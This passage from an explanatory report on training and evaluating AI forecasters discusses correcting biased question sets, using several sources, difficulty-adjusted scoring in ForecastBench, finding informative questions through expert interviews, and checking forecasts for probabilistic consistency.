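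This assumption fails if the training set and the target have different yes-rates because they contain different proportions of each topic. For example, both might consist of questions about new vaccines, of which 2% resolve Yes, and questions about swimming records, of which 95% do. The target has a higher yes-rate only because it contains a larger share of swimming questions. A model that has learned both rates needs no correction. Applying the formula would raise its vaccine forecasts from 2% to about 5% and its swimming forecasts from 95% to 98%, making both worse.

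The formula works better when selection depends only on the outcome. In the ministry's audit, negotiations that ended in a signature were eight times as likely to become questions as those that didn't. Dividing the odds by 8 turns a forecast of 30% back into 5%.

But that factor comes from a small sample. The set included 16 of 20 signed deals and 38 of 380 unsigned ones, which gives the factor a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 to 11.6. The corrected forecast could be anywhere from 3.5% to 7%.

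The target's yes-rate can be just as uncertain, since nobody knows what share of next year's questions will resolve Yes. Developers can estimate it from past questions, but in spring 2020 the yes-rate on Metaculus rose well above its historical level.

### Using more than one source

Developers can correct only for differences they have thought to measure. To protect against differences they haven't measured, they can take questions from several sources whose writers have different interests. They can also draw items at random from a list published in advance, such as the ministry's register, and write a question about every item drawn, so that writers can't skip negotiations that seem dull.

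A developer can check for source-specific bias by leaving one source of questions out of training. With four sources, the developer can train four models, each on three of the sources, and test each model on the fourth. If a model is well calibrated on new questions from its training sources but not on questions from the omitted one, it has probably learned patterns specific to those training sources. This test can't reveal a bias that all four sources share.

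Questions from different sources may also depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a hidden coin toss that sets the odds for a long series of other coins. If the hidden coin lands heads, each coin in the series has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, each has a one-third chance. Before the hidden toss, the right forecast for each coin is 50%. But if the hidden coin lands heads, a forecaster who always says 67% earns an average logarithmic score of −0.64, better than the −0.69 for saying 50%.

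A training set in which most questions depended on the 2024 US presidential election would similarly reward a model for assuming that the actual winner would win. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The forecast dates also have to change from period to period, so that any one election is still undecided in only one of them. The same precaution makes sense in training.

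### How human forecasters met the same problem

Comparisons of human forecasters have long faced a similar complaint. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that forecasters' average Brier scores depend on which events they choose to forecast. To correct for this, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill at the same time. Philip Tetlock also adjusted scores for question difficulty in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long-running study of political experts.

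ForecastBench has to adjust its scores because its AI models and human forecasters answered different questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the adjustment, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For platform questions, the estimate is the Brier score of the market's forecast. For template questions, it comes from a statistical model that estimates one effect for each question and one for each forecaster.

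In a simple example of the second method, Ann scores 0.10 on an easy set of questions, Ben scores 0.18 on a hard set, and Cara, who answers both, scores 0.12 on the easy set and 0.22 on the hard one. Ann beats Cara by 0.02 and Ben beats her by 0.04, so Ben ranks above Ann despite his worse raw score. This comparison assumes that Cara is equally skilled on both sets. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so comparing them relied entirely on intermediate models.

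Dominus reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. But the adjustment doesn't fully remove the effect of the question mix. When the market's Brier score is 0.10 higher on one platform question than on another, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher. Subtracting the full 0.10 therefore gives too good a score to anyone who answered questions on which the market did poorly. When Dominus corrected for the superforecasters' mix of questions, their adjusted score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

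Difficulty adjustment makes comparisons between forecasters fairer, but it doesn't improve a calibration reward. It subtracts the same amount from the score of every answer to a question, so the best answer stays the same. It also leaves each question's weight in the training average unchanged.

### Finding questions nobody has asked

Other researchers try to find better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters in 2022 and 2023 about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person for a probability and then for events that would substantially change it. They used the answers to write 75 questions, then arranged the most informative ones into trees of events that raise or lower the risk.

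Eight superforecasters then forecast these events and said how each outcome would change their estimate of the extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues used the answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is based on how much a forecaster expects to change their mind. Suppose somebody puts the risk at 2%. If an event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 20%, asking about it would change the estimate by less than 0.4 points on average. A question about an event with a 50% chance is more informative if the estimate would move to either 3% or 1% depending on whether it happens, because that is a change of a full point.

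Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Harms caused by AI made up 20% of the interview questions but 7% of a larger set of platform questions. The interviews revealed a gap that reweighting existing questions would not have.

This measure of informativeness is based on the beliefs of only eight people. McCaslin and colleagues also found weak evidence that the two groups valued different questions. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms, while the experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers had made AI systems safe. A developer who adopted either group's list would also adopt its view of what matters, and that view belongs in the written target.

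The interviews also took a lot of work, which McCaslin and colleagues suggest language models might reduce. Good Judgment is more sceptical. It reports that in its own trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or had ambiguous criteria, though the company sells human expertise in this area.

### Checking consistency when outcomes are years away

Many of the interview questions resolve in 2030 or later, so a calibration reward can't use them yet. A developer can still check whether a model's forecasts on these questions obey the rules of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) tests forecasts against ten such rules. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and the probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one.

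One measure of consistency treats the forecasts as prices and calculates the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, which is the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to 10 points away from 100%, but the profit is nearly six times as large because an error of the same size counts for more near 0% and 100%.

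They then compared inconsistency with Brier scores across forecasters built on several language models. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Rule | Correlation on platform questions | Correlation on questions generated from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two events both happening | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
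| At least one of two events happening | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some rules are therefore much more informative than others. The sample of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation.

Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In one experiment, adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule reduced violations of that rule but did not reliably improve the model's accuracy or its performance on other rules. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes three of the ten consistency checks without knowing anything. Rewarding consistency could therefore teach a model to give safe, uninformative answers.

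A failed consistency check shows that a model's forecasts contain some error, but a passed check doesn't show that they are accurate. If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the two errors must add up to 20 points, so the average of (p − q)² over the pair is at least 0.01, whatever the true probability is. If the forecasts add up to 100%, the check puts no lower or upper limit on the error. A model trained on the skewed questions about trade deals could give 30% to a signature and 70% to no signature, which is consistent even though the true chance of a signature is 5%.
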